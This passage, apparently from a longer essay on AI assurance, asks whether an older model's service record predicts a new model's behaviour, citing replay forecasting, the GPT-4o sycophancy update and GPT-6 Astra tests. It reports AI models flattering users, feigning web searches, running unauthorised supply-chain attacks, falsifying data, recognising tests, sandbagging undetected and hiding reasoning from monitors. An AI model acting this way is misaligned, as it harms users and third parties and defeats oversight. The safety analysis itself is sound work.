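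Data from use could fill part of this gap. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the July meeting, the AI Office explained how information about real-world use and behaviour can complement evaluations done before release. A stricter rule could require a reference model to have handled a stated number of requests, with its incidents and near misses recorded by version. The provider could then release the new model in stages and compare its incidents with those of the old one at the same stage. A widely used model might reach the required number of requests in weeks, but some harms, such as an attack planned with its help, could take much longer to come to light.

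## Does the record of one AI model predict how the next will behave?

A new version of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often makes familiar mistakes at about the same rate as the version it replaces. But some failure rates change severalfold, new kinds of misbehaviour appear, and a more capable model can do harm that its predecessor could not. A predecessor's record is a reliable guide only if it is long enough, reporting is complete, the changes between versions are harmless, and the operating conditions stay the same. Language models have unusually long records for common failures, but they meet the other three conditions poorly.

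### Why evidence from use matters

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If each user had one conversation a week, six weeks without a serious failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that such failures occur less than once in a billion conversations. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years without a serious failure to show the same rate per flight hour. The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure, but developers can at least search stored conversations for faults that nobody was looking for at the time.

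Evidence from use is also becoming more valuable because models increasingly recognise tests, and if a model behaves well only when tested, its test results will be misleading. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a set of tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on these tests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They then searched its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for signs that it knew its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) was being tested. They found such signs in 26.8 percent of the test runs and 0.018 percent of real ChatGPT conversations.

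The researchers also gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It identified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from every group of tests, including ordinary maths and coding tests, and mistook only 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests. The format, such as an exam-style question, often gave the test away. Recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves, but it makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret.

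### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a way to test a new model on its predecessor's conversations. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

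Replaying a predecessor's conversations with the new model combines the service record with a test. The record supplies realistic conditions, and the test shows how the new model behaves in them. Replayed conversations also look real to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models deployed between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts,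 was correct in seven.

Williams and colleagues also tried the simplest possible forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This purely actuarial forecast did well. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than the old model's rate in 11 of 20 categories but was no more accurate overall. The old rate was usually the better forecast where the rate changed little, while replay was better in 8 of the 11 categories where it changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This is partly inevitable, since a forecast of no change must fail where the change is large, but developers most need to know about those cases before release.

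One of those changes was a new behaviour called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, so GPT-5's record contained no sign of it. The researchers later found that replaying GPT-5's conversations with GPT-5.1 would have exposed it before release. However, the replay method's worst forecast was also for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 when the true rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the live service, which engineers can reduce.

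Replay is harder for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An unreleased agent could do damage on live systems, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real record only 11.6 percent of the time. The rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model could consult the original code and past tool responses.

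A more basic limit is that replay tests a new model only under the conditions the old one faced. Replaying Ariane 4's flights would not have shown how its software would behave on Ariane 5's trajectory. Similarly, people may give a more capable model new kinds of tasks.

Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10 percent chance of including a case. At 500 million conversations a week, the same failure would happen about 50 times a week.

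### How failure rates change between versions

Williams and colleagues' measurements also show how far a model's rates can move in a single update. These are some of the rates they found in real use, per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 |
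| Other sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 |

The combined rate for all nine kinds of disallowed content listed for this update rose by about 20 percent. A developer who looked only at that total would have missed that hateful replies had more than tripled. The rate of hateful replies fell back to 17.8 per 100,000 with the next model, GPT-5.2.

Some of these changes may have had causes other than the new model. Users' requests vary over time, and OpenAI also revised the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Rates often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models.

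An average score can rise even when the new model has lost some of the old one's abilities. Suppose the old model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 92. The new model may have gained six correct answers but missed four questions that the old one got right. A hospital or software company that depended on those four would find the update worse, even though the developer could truthfully report an improvement.

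Engineers can rarely tell in advance which of a language model's answers will change when it is retrained. With the engine control unit, they could concentrate on what the new processor affected. Retraining adjusts numbers that the model uses for many different tasks, so there may be no part that is clearly unaffected and still covered by the old record.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put its GPT-4o model into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. Even after five harmless updates in a row, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a developer's past successes would have given only about 86 percent confidence that the next would be harmless. An update in April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

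OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model learns to produce more replies like the ones that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

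A small change in how much each training signal counts can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 10 points and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 8. If the two signals count equally, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.5 points to 7. If users' ratings count for 60 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 7.

The update went through several checks before release:

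- Automated tests of abilities and behaviour generally gave good results.
- Safety tests looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI released the update because users in a trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on this change because it relied on users' approval, which the update had trained the model to win. A model that had become too agreeable would therefore do well in it.

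OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an example, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

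In this case, as with the 737 MAX, reviewers approved changes separately and missed their combined effect. But a chatbot update is much easier to withdraw than an aircraft. Fast withdrawal limits the harm from a bad update, though it doesn't help people who have already acted on bad advice.

The way people used ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use it for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Excessive agreement does more harm to someone in a crisis than to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. Even an unchanged GPT-4o might therefore have become more dangerous as people came to rely on it for such advice. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release, and added tests for sycophancy.

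### Was GPT-6 Astra safer than its predecessor?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that the company gave both models 54,218 tasks its employees had earlier given to Codex, its coding agent. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the two models were equally prone to such misbehaviour, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

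Astra also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested more often than Sol did, in 9.6 percent of the tasks compared with 2.8 percent. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the models in a more tempting situation, a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to have been left accessible by accident. Other AI models simulated every outside system, so no attack could harm anyone. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks.

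OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often attacked targets outside the exercise. It created fake identities to deceive software developers, posted comments disputing accurate security reviews, and submitted malicious code to public projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply chain attack, which reaches victims through software they use, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

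Astra did this much less often when its instructions were clearer. In an earlier round described in the system card, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI also warns that Astra may have acted differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence about real use. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they exceeded their permitted limits.

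OpenAI and AISI may both be right, since Astra could behave better than Sol in everyday coding but worse when a difficult task offers a forbidden shortcut. Part of the increase in attacks may also reflect greater skill. Suppose both models start an attack in 40 percent of runs, but Sol succeeds in 16 percent of its attempts and Astra in 73 percent. Sol will then complete attacks in about 6 percent of runs and Astra in about 29 percent, even though they are equally willing to attack. The distinction makes little difference to someone whose software is attacked. AISI also found more unauthorised attack activity of various kinds from Astra, so skill may not explain the whole increase.

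Apollo's results for Astra were better still. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41 percent of Apollo's samples, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

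OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the version after GPT-6 Astra. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, it did so because it was concerned that existing safeguards might not stop supply chain attacks by future models. If so, the release of GPT-6 Astra did not establish whether even a close successor was safe to release.

### Abilities the old model did not have

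In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to take control of it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, at a cost of $168.

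AISI spent five months building the test network and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra cracked it in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The record of earlier models was therefore a poor guide, as was the judgement of experts who had studied those models closely. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

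The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Sol never succeeded, while its successors did every time.

A weak model's record of good behaviour reflects both its inclinations and its limitations. A model that has never broken into a well-defended network may be unwilling to do so, or merely unable. The Therac-20's record similarly reflected both its software and its protective circuits. Even a billion harmless conversations with the old model cannot show what its inclinations were, which matters if the next model lacks the old one's limitations.

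### Failures that the logs miss

The four GPT-5-series models that Williams and colleagues studied all came out within about seven months. Each handled an enormous number of conversations, but some harms depend more on time than on how much a model is used. A user may become dependent on a chatbot over a year, or a criminal may take months to carry out an attack planned with its help. The developer may have replaced the model twice before such harms occur.

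People also fail to report many harms. For example, those affected by a sycophantic reply may give it a thumbs-up. The conversation is logged, but it isn't marked as a failure until someone checks. The logs available to researchers are incomplete too. Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT sample left out business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

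Hidden misbehaviour may also become harder to find. Graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to tell deception from an honest mistake, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's. When researchers told the models to reason in a particular way, such as without using certain words, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases and Sol in 16.1 percent, for reasoning of similar length. Monitors given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those given everything generally did worse with Astra.

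A decline in detection can look like an improvement in safety. Suppose an old model misbehaves seriously 100 times in a million tasks and monitors catch 90 percent of the cases. A new model misbehaves 120 times in as many tasks and monitors catch 70 percent. The company will count 90 incidents for the old model and 84 for the new one. A fair comparison requires knowing how many cases the monitors missed for each model.

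### Can AI developers borrow from aviation?

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby have spent decades working on the safety of critical systems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they argue that AI developers should learn from that work but have so far adopted only weak parts of it, such as having testers attack a model and then adjusting its training.

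In Bloomfield and Rushby's account, engineers first describe the surroundings in which a system will work and what it must do there. They look for ways it could cause harm, set safety requirements, and check that those requirements cover every hazard they have found. The last step is to specify the system in detail and verify that it meets the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby say no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure in that step. The failures have come from inadequate requirements, as with the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor.

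Nobody understands in detail how a trained language model produces its answers, so verification is weak. The developer also doesn't know everything people will use the model for, so it cannot list all the hazards. This matters for a predecessor's record because safety depends on both the system and its surroundings. The FAA approves software as part of a particular aircraft, not separately. Safe use as a writing assistant likewise does not give a model a safety record as an agent with access to a company's servers.

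Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding a poorly understood component with simpler ones that engineers can check thoroughly. One of these might be a guard that blocks an agent from contacting any system outside an approved list, whatever the agent's reasoning. The guard's service record could remain relevant when the model is replaced, though a more capable model may find ways around the guard that earlier models never tried.

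Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was more optimistic in 2021 and 2022. He thought developers could make AI safe by adopting the best practices of other engineering fields, and called for detailed specifications of how a model should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who once worked at an engineering firm, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself.

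Byrnes accepts that careful engineering can make something work the first time. His former colleagues built an instrument for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test it there beforehand, but it worked. However, they knew exactly what the instrument had to do and understood how it worked. Nobody could specify so exactly what an AI has to do when it invents businesses nobody has thought of. Byrnes still considers the engineers' standards a bare minimum for AGI, because a powerful AI that turned against people might leave no chance to correct the mistake. He says he does not know how to meet those standards.

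Others argue that if AI improves gradually, developers can find each problem while it is still minor and correct it before the next release. Byrnes compares this to responding to a fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere by testing one with a tenth of the yield, then two tenths, and so on. Each harmless explosion would show only that the danger lay at a higher yield. One reader of his essay replied that engineers could still make AI highly reliable at narrower tasks. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a dry indoor track and useless in cold rain.

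Recent evidence partly supports each side. In AISI's attack simulation, the rate rose from zero to 6.3 to 29.2 percent over three models, so measuring it at each step gave a warning. On Zero Energy, success went from none to all between Sol and Astra, so counting successful break-ins gave no warning, though measuring partial progress might have. Small steps therefore help most when a danger grows visibly and its first instances are survivable. Excessive flattery and clumsy attacks on outside computers meet those conditions, but the loss of control that concerns Byrnes may not.

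### What a usable scheme would need

To get credit for an earlier model's record, a developer would first have to keep versions fixed and identifiable. A version should include the model, system prompt, tools and safeguards, since changing any of these can change behaviour. Current figures often don't meet this standard. The Astra system card notes that its results for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first launched.

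Developers would also need to share incident reports that outsiders can learn from. AISI published a good example after agents in one of its own evaluations took unauthorised action on the live internet. It reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. Readers can calculate a rate because AISI gave the number of runs as well as incidents. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is another example, which the programmer Simon Willison compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

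Public databases alone cannot yet predict how a new model will behave. The OECD's AI monitor sorts news articles into incidents and hazards, and its entry *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) classified the release as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. News reports rarely include how often people used a model without trouble. Outsiders can get some evidence by replaying public conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data.

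Limiting how much can change in one release would make it easier to find the cause of a bad result. If an update combines three changes, developers can test all eight combinations of including or omitting each one, but ten changes produce 1,024 combinations. Such a limit suits updates to an existing model such as GPT-4o. A new flagship model would exceed it, and its predecessor's record should count for little in judging it, much as a substantially changed aircraft needs a new type certificate.

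The developer could then release the new version to a few users first and expand access as evidence accumulated, keeping the old version ready to restore. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, first restricting its use inside the company, then widening internal access, and then releasing it to selected organisations. A small release limits how many people a sycophantic model affects, but it offers less protection against an agent that attacks outside systems, because a single copy can harm people who never chose to use it.

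For harms without precedent, developers need a method that does not rely on past behaviour, because a model that has so far lacked the means to cause such harm would have the same empty record as a safe one. They can test what a model is able to do with its safeguards off, and require protections that would hold even if the model misbehaved. OpenAI took this approach when it concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and called for safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself.

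Such tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as a minimum, since better tools or a larger budget might have led to better results. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, without its monitors noticing. Safeguards therefore need to allow for abilities somewhat beyond those testers have seen. The size of that margin is a matter of judgement, and even well-informed judgement can be too optimistic, as it was in AISI's forecast for Zero Energy.
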